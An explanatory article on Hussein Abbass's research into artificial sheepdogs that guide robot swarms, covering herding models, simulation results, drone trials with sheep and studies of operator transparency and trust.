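# Hussein Abbass's research on swarm shepherding and human-swarm teaming

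## Why Abbass proposes a sheepdog for robot swarms

Swarm shepherding steers a group of simple robots from outside the group. A more capable machine, the artificial sheepdog, moves towards or around the robots, and the whole group shifts as they react to its approach. A person in the role of the farmer gives the sheepdog its task. Hussein Abbass, a professor at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales (UNSW), has developed the idea with many co-authors. UNSW lists swarm robotics, human-swarm teaming and trusted autonomy among his fields.

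His closest partner in framing the proposal was Robert Hunjet, who in 2021 led research on advanced vehicles at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian government's defence research agency. In *Smart Shepherding*, Abbass and Hunjet (2021) credit the Office of Naval Research Global, the international arm of the US Navy's research office, with funding their chapter. Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) credit the same office in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, a paper Abbass co-wrote on making swarms understandable to the people who work with them. UNSW also names US Air Force and US Army research bodies as partners, and advertises the technology as a way for commanders to take responsibility for large swarms.

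### Swarms and boids

Each robot in a swarm follows local rules based on its own state and its immediate surroundings, including neighbouring robots. The group's behaviour emerges from these interactions, and no robot holds a plan for the whole group. In *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) named two main advantages: the group survives the failure of individual robots, and it can grow without much extra coordination. They also noted that most robot swarms were still limited to laboratories or simulations.

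The best-known rules come from computer animation. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate flocks of birds without scripting each bird's path. Reynolds (1987) gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them by steering for their centre. Roboticists now usually call these separation, alignment and cohesion. Each rule produces an acceleration in some direction, and the program applies these accelerations in order until the boid reaches its acceleration limit. In an emergency, a boid can therefore briefly stop steering for the centre of the flock.

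In an earlier version of Reynolds's model, every boid steered for the centre of the entire flock, so a widely scattered flock would converge on one point all at once. The motion looked like flocking only after Reynolds restricted each boid to a local view, which also let a flock split around an obstacle.

Simple rules are attractive in robotics because, as Abbass and Hunjet point out, they run quickly on cheap processors, use little battery power and, since each robot relies on local information, put little load on the radio network. The complexity lies in the interactions between the robots rather than in each robot's software.

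### From a review to a book

In *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach*, Long, Sammut and colleagues (2020) trace robot shepherding to the Robot Sheepdog Project of the late 1990s, whose researchers used ducks because sheep were too large to experiment with easily. Their robot tracked the ducks by camera, approached until they bunched together, and pushed them to a goal. The review, whose last author is Abbass, defines shepherding as guiding a swarm from an initial location to a target location. One agent plans the route, and the members of the swarm control only their own motion.

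Springer published Abbass and Hunjet's edited book, *Shepherding UxVs for Human-Swarm Teaming*, in March 2021. A UxV is any uncrewed vehicle, whether it operates in the air, on the ground, or on or under water. Human-swarm teaming means people and a swarm exchanging information as they work toward a shared goal. The book's aim is to design artificial sheepdogs that can guide such vehicles, or live animals, without overloading the communication links. Its thirteen chapters cover topics such as training a sheepdog by trial and reward, herding with drones, software that recognises what a flock is doing, and measuring operators in real time. One chapter, which UNSW's *Dr Aya Hussein* page lists as by Hussein and Abbass, uses a shepherd to help a swarm reach a collective decision rather than to guide its movement. The editors acknowledge that some chapters offer conceptual designs with no working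 implementation.

### The argument for a sheepdog

The opening chapter, *Smart Shepherding*, begins with two things that local rules do not give a swarm: a mission ("how does the swarm know what it is meant to do?") and a way to receive orders. Kolling and colleagues give good reasons for wanting the second. An operator may spot a failing in the automation, know something the robots cannot sense, or need to tell them that the goal has changed.

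The next premise is that humans, dogs and sheep have unequal abilities. Humans have the most cognitive ability, followed by dogs and then sheep, but dogs have the most physical ability, followed by sheep and then humans. Abbass and Hunjet put the top speed of sheep at 40 km/h and of sheepdogs at 50. The fastest human on record reached nearly 45, but few farmers could run that fast, and even a sprinter couldn't sustain it. Working together therefore extends the farmer's physical abilities and the dog's cognitive abilities.

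This ranking holds for animals, but a designer chooses the speeds of vehicles and so must give the artificial sheepdog some physical advantage over the robots it herds. Simulations by Hoshi and co-workers, which Long and colleagues review, support this, since herding went much better when the dog could outrun the flock.

The third premise is that a single dog can move many sheep. Sheep respond to the dog, so whoever controls the dog can influence the sheep, and the more disciplined the flock, the larger it can be. UNSW claims that its technology can "scale arbitrarily to any size", but *Planning-Assisted Context-Sensitive Autonomous Shepherding of Dispersed Robotic Swarms in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments*, a 2023 paper on herding among obstacles, reports that the rule-based sheepdog on which much later work builds could not handle a large flock. Several simulations in the review by Long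 and colleagues found two dogs better than one, and in one three-dimensional case the researchers used seven dogs to guide three agents. Whether a few dogs can control many sheep therefore depends on the herding rules and the flock, and a designer has to establish it each time.

Abbass and Hunjet conclude from these premises that a person should direct a few sheepdogs and leave the swarm to react. This shepherd has an overall intent, which may include conflicting aims such as moving the flock fast without frightening it, and breaks it down into concrete tasks such as collecting strays or driving the flock. The dog does not need to know the overall mission. Real handlers already work this way, using short commands such as "come-bye", which sends the dog clockwise around the flock. The shepherd is normally a human, though the chapter also allows for an artificial one.

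Abbass and Hunjet also see secrecy as a benefit. The sheep never receive the goal, only a series of pushes, and no single push reveals the plan. That should help if an enemy captures one robot or intercepts one exchange. It helps less against an enemy who can watch the whole flock and infer the goal from its movement. The chapter's own sheepdog design includes software that infers other agents' intent this way.

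### What counts as a swarm, and as shepherding

The chapter defines a team as "a group of organised individuals joined together to execute team-level tactics and actions". A swarm is a team whose members use a synchronisation strategy to align their actions in space, time or both. Abbass and Hunjet allow many such strategies. Each member may adjust to its neighbour, like people forming a line, or all may act together on a signal from a shared clock or a farmer's whistle.

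This notion of a swarm is broader than the usual one because it does not require the members to be simple or their coordination to arise from local interaction. Drones flying a timed display from a common clock would qualify, and so would a well-drilled pack of sheepdogs. Yet the argument's first premise, that a swarm lacks a mission and a way to receive orders, fits only boid-like groups that follow local rules. A swarm that shares a clock or responds to a whistle already has some kind of channel for receiving orders.

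In the chapter, Abbass and Hunjet draw three features of shepherding from dictionary definitions of the verb. First, shepherding guides a group through a space, which may be physical, a computer network or a field of ideas. Second, the agents being guided may be animals, people, robots or software, as long as they are receptive to the guide. Third, the guide looks after the agents' welfare. A sheepdog, for example, stops before it gets close enough to scare the sheep. For robots, Abbass and Hunjet translate welfare into the risk of collision, the energy left in the battery, and the load on memory and processor.

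The third criterion separates shepherding from plain group steering. It is demanding because the guide needs a model of how those it guides will respond. The 2020 review's definition does not include this criterion. By the chapter's standard, a herding algorithm that only delivers its flock to the target would not count as shepherding.

### Why make a robot flee?

A farmer needs a dog because sheep cannot take detailed orders, but robots can, since someone writes their software and many carry a radio. In the usual model of shepherding, the sheep are boids with one extra force that pushes them away from the sheepdog. The designer has to add this rule for fleeing, and could as easily add one for following or for obeying a message.

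Reynolds had done the latter in 1987. His boids had a "migratory urge". A script passed a target direction or position to the flock, each boid stored it, and the flock turned that way. An animator could lead the flock by moving the target along a path. The premise that a swarm has no mission and no channel for orders therefore holds for the three flocking rules alone, but not for the program that made them famous. Broadcast orders can also work for large groups. In *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011) cite work in which simple "plays", such as grouping or searching, were enough to manage simulated teams of 50 to 200 robots.

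Another option is to place a leader inside the swarm. Abbass and Hunjet acknowledge that researchers have steered swarms by manipulating one member and letting the effect spread. They argue that shepherding is "more disciplined" but offer no experiment comparing the two.

Goodrich and colleagues made such a comparison in their 2011 report, using simulations in which a human steered either a leader, which the other agents followed, or a predator, from which they fled. A sheepdog is a predator in this sense. Both let the human influence the group, but leaders gave the human more influence. In *What Types of Interactions do Bio-Inspired Robot Swarms and Flocks Afford a Human?* (2012), Goodrich, Kerman and colleagues again found leaders more effective with coherent flocks, but predators could divide a flock into smaller ones, which improved performance on some problems. The 2011 simulations assumed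 perfect communication between neighbours and an operator who could see every agent, so they do not show what would happen with real vehicles. The simulated predator also lacked a trained sheepdog's repertoire of herding moves. Still, the simulations are evidence against any general preference for repulsion.

Leaders can fail to keep a swarm together or on course. In *Leadership through influence*, Bernardi, Eftimie and Painter (2021) modelled leaders that differ from their followers in sense of direction, speed or conspicuousness. Any one of these differences could be enough to steer the swarm, but with badly chosen settings the swarm split, dispersed or moved away from the target. According to *Distributed Cohesive Control for Robot Swarms* (2015), a swarm with several leaders may stretch until its members lose contact. A sheepdog may have an advantage here because gathering strays is part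 of its job, although neither study tests this.

The best argument for using a sheepdog instead of broadcasting is that it needs less bandwidth. A broadcast has to reach every robot, while a sheepdog only has to be near enough for the robots to sense it. This matters wherever radio is scarce or jammed. Long and colleagues describe simulations by Özdemir, Gauci and Groß in which herding robots with no memory, no computing capacity and a single line-of-sight sensor circled the swarm and slowly moved it toward the goal. The bandwidth argument doesn't favor sheepdogs over leaders, however, because robots can track a leader by sight just as well.

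Shepherding is also not the only way to control a swarm through a few points. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich agree that a human will struggle to influence a swarm robot by robot, but they propose managing the collective patterns into which it settles. A leader also gives the operator a single point of control. The sheepdog has the added advantage that it can be a different kind of machine from the swarm members. It can fly while they drive or float, and it can carry sensors and planning software that would be too expensive to fit to every member. In an earlier design that Long and colleagues describe, a drone guided a swarm of uncrewed boats that measured waves. The boats were attracted to goal locations as well as repelled by the drone, so a designer can combine the methods. Relying on a few sheepdogs sacrifices some of the robustness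 that makes swarms attractive, because losing a few machines can leave the swarm without guidance.

The problem is different when nobody can reprogram or message the members, as with livestock or birds near an airport. Long and colleagues report trials in which a drone turned a flock of loons away from protected airspace. Egrets also turned away when the drone kept its distance, but when it came too close they changed height and kept flying toward the airport. Animals can also lose their fear. Thirty sheep in a paddock first moved off when a wheeled robot was 60 metres away, but after two more trials they let it come within 10 metres.

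A sheepdog might similarly guide robots that belong to someone else, but only if they are receptive, which is the chapter's second mark. A stranger's drones will give way to a sheepdog if their software already makes them avoid approaching aircraft, but not if it makes them hold their course.

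## How an artificial sheepdog guides a swarm

In most of this research, the artificial sheepdog fetches any sheep that has strayed too far and otherwise pushes the flock towards the goal. The model comes from mathematicians, biologists and computer scientists in Sweden and Britain who wanted to explain how real dogs herd sheep. Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the shepherding problem*, note that earlier simulated herders typically needed help to herd more than 40 animals, while a single working dog can herd 80 or more. Abbass's group uses their model as a baseline, and in much of its own work it looks for situations where the model fails and tries to fix those failures.

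### How the sheep move

The simulation runs in time steps. A sheep more than 65 m from the dog grazes, which means that it mostly stands still and has a 5% chance of moving at each step. Once the dog is closer than that, the sheep chooses its new heading H′ as a weighted sum of five directions:

H′ = h·H + c·C + ρₐ·Rₐ + ρₛ·Rₛ + e·ε

| Direction | Meaning | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| H | the way the sheep was already going (inertia) | h = 0.5 |
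| C | towards the centre of its n nearest neighbours | c = 1.05 |
| Rₐ | away from any sheep within 2 m | ρₐ = 2 |
| Rₛ | directly away from the dog | ρₛ = 1 |
| ε | a random direction (noise) | e = 0.3 |

Each direction is a vector of length one, so its weight alone determines its influence. The sheep then moves 1 m along H′, regardless of the sum's length.

Suppose a sheep was already walking east, its neighbours are to the east, the dog is due south of it, and no other sheep is within 2 m. Without noise, the sum is 1.55 to the east and 1 to the north, so the sheep walks about 33 degrees north of east, more towards its neighbours than away from the dog.

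Strömbom and colleagues gave repulsion between sheep the largest weight because the flock would otherwise collapse into a point. They weighted attraction to neighbours slightly above fear of the dog because real sheep tend to bunch up, rather than scatter, when a dog appears.

Because the vectors have a fixed length, a dog 10 m away pushes with the same force as one 60 m away. Only the direction of the push changes, so the dog steers by choosing where to stand. Abbass and Hunjet mention that a designer can instead make the push depend on distance.

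### When the dog collects and when it drives

At each step the dog compares the flock's spread with a threshold, f(N) = rₐ·N^(2/3), where N is the number of sheep and rₐ is the distance (2 m) within which sheep repel one another. A round flock would fit within rₐ·√N of its centre, and the larger exponent leaves room for an uneven shape.

If any sheep is further than f(N) from the flock's centre, the dog collects by heading for a point rₐ beyond the furthest sheep, on the line from the centre through that sheep. If every sheep is within f(N), the dog drives by heading for a point rₐ·√N behind the flock, on the side away from the goal. The dog moves 1.5 m per step and the sheep move 1 m, but the dog stops whenever it is within 3rₐ, or 6 m, of any sheep. The real dog the researchers watched rarely went very close to the sheep, because that splits a flock.

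With 64 sheep the threshold is 2 × 64^(2/3) = 32 m. If a sheep is 40 m from the centre, the dog goes to collect it, aiming for a point 42 m out, just beyond the stray. The dog can't reach that point while the stray stays put, because it has to stop 6 m from the stray. But aiming there brings the dog in behind the stray, which then flees towards the flock. Once all 64 sheep are within 32 m of the centre, the dog switches to driving and aims for a point 2 × √64 = 16 m behind the flock.

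Strömbom and colleagues do not specify whether those 16 m start at the flock's centre or at its rear edge. The later version in *Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms* (2022), by Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues, including Abbass, measures from the centre and uses the threshold distance, which would put the dog 32 m back. Two simulations described as using the Strömbom model can therefore place the dog differently.

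### Simulated dogs and a real one

The simulated dog weaves from side to side behind the flock, as working dogs do, although its rules don't include weaving. Sheep drift off at the edges as the flock moves, and the dog leaves its driving position to fetch them from one flank and then the other. Earlier programmers had coded the weaving explicitly.

Strömbom and colleagues compared the simulation with recordings of a trained Australian Kelpie and 46 merino ewes, all wearing satellite trackers. On three days the dog brought the flock to the gate of a five-hectare field with little more guidance than "bring them home". The real and simulated dogs most often stayed about 10 m from the flock's centre, and they spent similar shares of their time driving and collecting.

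This is decent evidence that the two rules describe what a dog does, but weaker evidence that the dog follows them, since the researchers had set some of the model's parameters to mimic these animals and had only one dog, one flock and three runs. The program also has access to the position of every sheep, which a dog at ground level behind a large flock does not.

### Where fixed rules fail

The dog's success depends heavily on how many neighbours each sheep responds to. Strömbom and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each combination of flock size (up to 150) and number of neighbours. The dog always succeeded when each sheep was drawn to the centre of at least 53% of the flock. Below that level, success in flocks of more than 30 became less likely and eventually rare, because the flock split into stable subgroups.

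That is a drawback for robotics, because much of the appeal of a swarm is that its members need only local information. In a swarm of 100, each robot would have to track 53 others. The researchers tried a dog that attends to the 20 nearest sheep and brings the flock home in batches. With 201 sheep that each followed 20 neighbours, it succeeded in 56 of 100 runs. When it failed, it typically got stuck between two or more clusters, although even in flocks of 200 it brought in 80% of the sheep on average.

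A dog of this kind is a reactive agent, which maps what it senses directly to an action, without planning. According to Abbass and Hunjet, the designer therefore has to foresee every condition the agent might meet and supply the right response. *The Limits of Reactive Shepherding Approaches for Swarm Guidance* (2020), by El-Fiqi, Campbell and colleagues including Hunjet and Abbass, studied herding with a limited sensing range and only local information. Hepworth and colleagues cite the study when they warn more broadly that reactive rules work in simple environments but are fragile when their assumptions fail, commonly because the sensor data are noisy or the swarm is more varied than the designer expected.

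A sharp threshold can also make the dog indecisive. If one of the 64 sheep hovers around the 32 m line, the dog may keep switching between collecting and driving and make little progress with either.

Hepworth and colleagues measured how well the fixed rule works when the sheep vary. They defined seven types of simulated sheep, which differ in their attraction to the flock, their repulsion from one another and from the dog, and their speed. From these they built eleven swarms of 20 members, seven uniform and four mixed. They also gave the dog five ways of driving, from the whole flock down to a single sheep, and five choices of which sheep to collect, for a total of 25 tactics, including the 2014 rule. They planned 30 trials of each tactic on each swarm, or 8,250 simulated missions. The table gives success rates for seven of the eleven swarms.

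| Simulated swarm | 2014 rule | Best tactic for that swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sheep | 100% | 100% |
| All as fast as the dog, weakly drawn to the flock, weakly repelled by the dog | 37% | 83% |
| All strongly repelled by one another | 37% | 100% |
| All strongly repelled by one another and weakly drawn to the flock | 7% | 30% |
| Three types mixed | 62% | 90% |
| Four types mixed | 33% | 87% |
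| 80% strongly repelled by the dog and weakly drawn to the flock, 20% standard | 50% | 50% |

The five differences in the table are statistically significant. In all five cases, the best tactic was for the dog to collect the sheep furthest from the goal, whereas the 2014 rule picks the sheep furthest from the flock. This small change to the rule recovers much of the lost performance, but it helps little when the sheep have only a weak tendency to flock together.

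The 2014 rule wasted effort even on standard sheep, where it never failed. Hepworth and colleagues score stability by dividing success by one plus the number of times the dog changes its decision. The 2014 rule scored 0.06, or roughly 16 changes per mission, while the steadiest tactic scored 0.32, or about two.

### Recognising the swarm

Using the better tactic for every swarm gains little, because it does worse on some of the others. Across all eleven swarms, the best single tactic succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 64% for the 2014 rule. Using the best tactic for each swarm would raise the average to about 83%. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because it takes the highest of 25 results after the fact and assumes that the dog knows which swarm it is facing.

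Hepworth, Hussein, Darryn Reid and Abbass had worked on that recognition problem in *Swarm Analytics* (2022). They used information markers, statistics computed from the members' movements that help to identify what kind of agent is moving. In the context-aware sheepdog, a separate observer program calculates these markers from the positions of all the sheep over a window of 60 time steps. It classifies each sheep as one of the seven types to estimate the swarm's mix. It then compares this mix, and markers for the whole swarm, with the eleven swarms in its library.

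If one kind of swarm is clearly the most likely, the program gives the dog a tactic suited to that kind. If none stands out, the program determines only whether the swarm is uniform or mixed and picks a tactic that works well for that broader class. It also sets how often the dog may reconsider its behaviour, which is meant to stop the dog from switching back and forth at the threshold. The dog itself remains a simple reactive agent.

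The group then ran ten simulated missions with this system and ten without it for each swarm, 110 of each in total, and reported successful herding of both uniform and mixed swarms. According to the group, the dog began by collecting the sheep furthest from the goal both with and without the system. If so, the dog without the system was a stronger baseline than the 2014 rule.

The group built the library from the same eleven swarms it used for testing, so the results don't show how well the dog would guide a swarm outside the library, such as one with an eighth type of agent. The classifier would have to assign that agent to one of its seven existing types. The observer also needs every member's position, which a sheepdog with short-range sensors in a jammed environment may not have.

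### From a manoeuvre to a mission

Choosing a tactic does not settle who decides that the flock should move, where to, and by when. Abbass and Hunjet address this in their 2021 chapter with a five-level architecture that expands a three-level scheme by Reynolds. Their example mission is to bring all the sheep to a goal within 30 minutes, without stressing them, using two sheepdogs of one type and three of another.

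The top level records the mission's objectives, resources and constraints. A goal planner on the second level divides the mission into parts, for example 20 minutes to collect the sheep, seven to drive them to the goal and three to patrol them there. The last three minutes are also a reserve in case the sheep are slow. The third level selects behaviours for each part. To collect the sheep, the dogs need to sense outlying animals, choose a formation, take up positions and pursue. The fourth level turns these behaviours into pushes and pulls like those in the sheep's equation, and weights them by circumstances such as each dog's remaining energy. The lowest level drives the motors.

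A second set of modules handles judgement. One might detect a stray and predict that it will reach inaccessible bush in three minutes. Another assesses consequences, for example that singling out a particular sheep will make the flock harder to drive because that sheep leads the others.

The shepherd and the dog use the same design at different scales. One part of the shepherd's mission, such as "collect the sheep at this location", becomes the dog's whole mission. The shepherd does the planning, so the dog can be a light, fast and mostly reactive machine.

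Abbass and Hunjet present this as a design, and the times in their example 30-minute mission are invented. They note that the 2014 rule would fit into the architecture but leave many modules empty or trivial, because it assumes the dog already has all the information it needs. The context-aware sheepdog of Hepworth and colleagues implements part of the middle of the architecture by recognising the swarm and selecting behaviours. It does not plan missions, and its success measures omit the requirement that the sheep stay calm.

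### A drone and twelve sheep

In *Drone approach parameters leading to lower stress sheep flocking and movement*, Yaxley, Joiner and Abbass (2021) flew a small commercial drone with a loudspeaker towards Dorper sheep in a 250 m square paddock. They shuffled twelve sheep into flocks of three to seven and fitted three sheep in each flock with heart-rate monitors to measure stress.

The researchers varied the drone's height (2, 5 or 10 m), its speed (4, 10 or 25 km/h), its flight path and its sound, which was a siren, a barking border collie, a motorbike, music or only the engine. Testing every combination would have taken 405 runs, so they chose 18 combinations and flew each three times, for a total of 54 runs. Each approach began 200 m away and ended when the sheep bunched and started to move off, or when the drone came within 20 m. They also stopped an approach if a sheep's heart rate passed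 200 beats per minute, and cut short three runs for safety.

Sound made the biggest difference. Sheep raised their heads at a mean distance of 51 m when they heard only the engine, and at a median of 82 m when the speaker was on. They started to move away at a median of 33 m without the speaker and 45 m with it. On average, they started moving at 64 m in response to barking and 36 m in response to the siren, but their heart rates were similar, at 164 and 158 beats per minute.

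For comparison, Yaxley and colleagues give a resting rate of about 80 beats per minute and an average of around 163 for sheep being driven vigorously. The drone therefore did not leave the sheep calm, but their heart rates peaked lower than when a dog or a motorbike brought the same animals to the paddock, which is the comparison that matters to a farmer.

The sheep also got used to the drone. Their mean heart rate at the start of the drive fell from 162 beats per minute in the first round to 144 and 142 in the next two. Yet they moved off when the drone was farther away, at a median of 53 m in the last round compared with 34 m in the first. The 2014 model uses a constant reaction distance, but the distance for these sheep changed between rounds.

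The evidence for specific flight settings is weaker. Yaxley and colleagues recommend starting a drive with barking, a height of 10 m and a speed of 25 km/h. The support for that height and speed comes only from the final round and is not significant at the usual 5% level. Their optimisation, which tried to maximise distance while limiting heart rate, selected 2 m and 4 km/h instead, but the regression behind it was not significant either. There were only twelve sheep, and each met the drone at least 21 times, so it is also hard to separate the effect of a setting from the effect of experience.

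People, not a herding algorithm, controlled the drone, and each run ended as soon as the flock began to move. The trial therefore tested only the start of a drive, not collecting strays or steering the flock to a goal. Yaxley and colleagues name longer driving and collecting tasks as their next step. They want software to turn the farmer's intentions into low-stress waypoints for a human pilot, and eventually aim for autonomous herding.

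## How people come to understand and trust a swarm

An operator who directs a swarm through an artificial sheepdog can see the sheepdog's movements but not the calculations behind them. Suppose it is driving 64 robots towards a goal when it suddenly leaves the flock. The sheepdog may be fetching a stray, running out of power or malfunctioning, and the operator has to decide quickly whether to step in.

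Abbass's group uses "transparency" for what would help people understand and trust a swarm. Many researchers use the word without defining it well, and some treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. In HST3, their 2021 architecture for human-swarm teaming, Hepworth and colleagues use transparency as the umbrella term for interpretability, explainability and predictability.

### What the operator needs to know

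*JSwarm* (Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet, 2022), a paper on a command language for swarms, gives the group's formal definition of interpretability as a kind of translation, which maps a sentence in one language to a sentence in another. The sheepdog's software works in velocities, and a long list of them would mean little to most operators. A useful translation might be "the sheepdog is heading for a point behind robot 12".

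Explainability means giving the reason for a goal, behaviour or action. In this case, the sheepdog is collecting robot 12 because it has drifted 40 m from the flock's centre, and the sheepdog collects any robot more than 32 m out.

Predictability means inferring new facts from known ones. For example, an operator might predict that the sheepdog will push robot 12 back to the flock and start driving again in about a minute. The operator can then leave the sheepdog alone, and will notice if it takes longer.

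An operator can have one of these without the others. Someone who has watched fifty missions may predict the sheepdog's return without knowing the 32 m rule. A complete log of the software's reasoning would explain the turn only to someone who can read the log.

The group defines transparency as a function that determines how much of each kind of information one agent shows another, and in what language. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues define it more simply in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, as observers' ability to freely observe information about a system. A sheepdog that broadcast every velocity would be highly transparent by this simpler definition, but Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet worry that such a stream would overload the person receiving it. Their own definition suits a busy operator better, but it gives a lot of power to whoever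 chooses what the operator sees, and it doesn't require that person to include the facts that would reveal a mistake.

The HST3 architecture links transparency to trust through situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, describes the goal as calibrated trust, meaning that people trust a system neither too much nor too little. The paper also cites meta-analyses that found a robot's performance and attributes shape trust more than human or environmental factors do. People may therefore come to trust a swarm because it keeps succeeding, whether or not they understand it.

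### A shared vocabulary

One of the group's tools for transparency is an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. Abbass and Hunjet proposed one for shepherding that defines 25 actions and seven tactics for an individual, seven actions and nine tactics for a team, and five formations, such as a line or an arc. They took many of the terms from robotics research and the rules of sheepdog competitions. Part of the work was standardising terms, because different authors had used different names for the same thing or used a term without defining it.

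A tactic combines several actions. "Singling", for example, means separating one sheep from the flock. The sheepdog "seeks" the sheep while the sheep stands still and "pursues" it once it runs. Near the target area, the sheepdog switches to "offset pursuing", keeping enough distance to stay out of the area. An operator who sees "singling" on a screen can expect this sequence and has reason to be suspicious if the sheepdog follows the sheep inside.

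Abbass and Hunjet expect the vocabulary to help with more than explanation. Software could use it to translate an explanation for users with different expertise, and engineers could use it to diagnose unwanted behaviour. A learning program could also restrict its search to behaviours that people have names for, which would speed up learning and keep the result understandable.

The terms take some learning. In this ontology, "fleeing" means steering away from something static and "evading" means steering away from something that moves, a distinction that ordinary English doesn't make. The labels also describe behaviour without justifying it, so someone who reads "singling" still doesn't know why the sheepdog chose that sheep.

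Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass (2022) extended the idea beyond sheepdogs with *Onto4MAT*, a general ontology for teams of people and artificial agents that uses swarm shepherding as its worked example. Baxter, Hepworth and colleagues (2022), in *On the Premise of a Swarm Guidance Ontology for Human-Swarm Teaming*, point to an imbalance that such an ontology might correct. The swarm sends people information to help them make decisions, but people send back only what the machines need to move. With a shared vocabulary, a person could also tell the swarm about goals and reasons.

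### A sheepdog that learns readable rules

A vocabulary helps only if the sheepdog's decisions can be expressed in it. If a neural network controls the sheepdog, its decisions come from thousands of numerical weights, and any explanation in words has to be reconstructed afterwards. In *Transparent Shepherding*, Debie, Fernandes Rojas and colleagues (2021) instead trained a sheepdog with XCS, a type of learning classifier system. An XCS keeps a population of if-then rules, each with an estimate of the reward for following it. It keeps the rules whose estimates prove accurate, creates variants of them, and removes poor ones. A person can read the conditions and actions in the rules that remain.

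The learned sheepdog needed about as many steps to bring the flock to its target as Strömbom's standard method, so readable rules need not reduce performance on a simple herding task. This result doesn't yet show a gain in transparency, because Strömbom's method already consists of two rules that anyone can understand. The advantage would come on new tasks for which nobody has written rules, which Debie and colleagues name as the promise of the approach. But a harder task may need many more rules, and a person who can read each of several hundred rules may still be unable to predict their combined effect.

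### A language with three verbs

JSwarm is meant to let people and machines exchange commands and reports without ambiguity. It is based on Jingulu, the language of the Jingili people in Australia's Northern Territory, which has only three main verbs: do, go and come. Speakers attach a root to one of these verbs to make the meaning specific. "He is looking at us" combines "see" with "do", because looking requires no movement. Bringing something combines "have" with "come".

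This structure suits shepherding because the usual models already describe all movement as attraction or repulsion:

| Verb | Force in the model | Example from shepherding |
|---|---|---|
| Come | attraction | the sheepdog moves to a collection point |
| Go | repulsion | a sheep moves away from the sheepdog |
| Do | none | the sheepdog stays where it is |

A command in JSwarm looks like this:

`Dog1.Come((x=40,y=40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5`

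The first set of brackets contains a place, a delay of 0 seconds and a duration of 30 seconds. The second contains no place, no delay and a duration of 20 seconds. In English, Dog1 should set off now, reach the point (40, 40) within 30 seconds and spend 20 seconds collecting Sheep5.

Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet want each sentence in the sheepdog's reports to correspond directly to something in its planning and motor control, partly for speed. In their example, the controller acts once a second, the planner produces a plan every five seconds and the sheepdog reports every 20 seconds. If a report took 25 seconds to compose, the sheepdog would fall behind and have to leave some of its actions unexplained.

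They also argue that direct correspondence makes a system easier to certify. If engineers can guarantee that the sheepdog will never accept an unethical request, and that the translation between levels is correct and complete, its motors will never carry out an unethical action. The argument works when someone could recognise the harm in the request itself, but it is weaker when the harm arises from the swarm's response. For example, an acceptable command to drive a flock north could still scatter robots across a road.

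The language can also still be ambiguous. "Go" stands for repulsion, but in one of the paper's examples a sheep must "go" to a location, so the reader has to know whether the sheep should reach a place or leave it.

The paper's demonstration is a log in which a sheepdog reports collecting a stray, moving to a driving point, and then driving the flock towards (100, 100). The goal is in the top left corner of a paddock 100 m square, so that destination must be wrong, whichever way the vertical axis runs. This is a small error in an illustrative example. It supports the case for readable logs, because a person can spot it, but it also shows that a precise log entry can be false.

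The log falls short of the group's own definition of an explanation. It records that the sheepdog is collecting a stray but omits the reason, which is that the stray has crossed a distance threshold. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet left tests with people for future work. They warned that such tests need a complex scenario, because nobody would feel the need for an explanation in a trivial one.

### Why a reliable swarm can be harder to oversee

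Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass have run experiments with people on trust, though not on JSwarm. Earlier studies disagreed about whether trust explains why people rely more on reliable automation. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020) reports an experiment in which 32 people supervised a simulated swarm of drones searching for targets. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target, and the participant accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers varied how often the swarm was right.

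Trust mediated the effect of reliability on reliance, which is how often people accepted the recommendations. People trusted a more reliable swarm more, and greater trust went with more acceptance. Higher reliability also led people to accept good recommendations more often, but to reject wrong ones less often. Reliability had no significant effect on response time.

As an invented example, suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations and 40 are wrong. An operator who refuses 75% of the wrong ones lets ten through. A better swarm makes only five wrong recommendations, but the operator now trusts it more and refuses just 40% of them, so three get through. The better swarm is still safer, but a designer who assumed the operator would still refuse 75% of the wrong recommendations would expect only about one to get through, less than half the actual number.

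The three researchers' second experiment that year, also with 32 participants, varied transparency as well as reliability. Trust was associated with higher reliance and faster responses whether it was based on the swarm's reliability or its transparency. But reliability-based trust was associated with fewer correct rejections of mistakes, and transparency-based trust with more. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a later paper on trust in teams of people and machines, summarizes this experiment as showing that reliability-based trust led participants to rely on the drones more than transparency-based trust did.

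A plausible reason is that an operator can't use a swarm's good record to tell good recommendations from bad ones, since the record supports them all equally. An operator who can see how the swarm reached a recommendation can check it. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass conclude that swarms must be designed to be transparent wherever people must take part in decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable.

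This evidence hardly justifies the word "necessary". Each experiment had only 32 participants, and the link between transparency-based trust and correct rejections is a correlation. People who understood the display best may have both trusted it more and caught more errors. Wrong decisions in the simulations also harmed nobody, and the tasks were too short to test what happens to an operator's attention after hours of correct recommendations. In the field, operators may never learn that a recommendation they accepted was wrong, so their trust could keep growing when it shouldn't.

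Studies of advice about individual vehicles had similar results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which participants chose an uncrewed vehicle for each mission with help from a recommender that was right 75% of the time. Some displays showed only how the recommender weighted the vehicles' capabilities, while others also showed how it made its calculations. This added information helped participants judge more accurately when to take the advice, but information about the recommender's confidence did not. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* omitted the least transparent display from its experiment because earlier work had consistently found that it led to poor outcomes.

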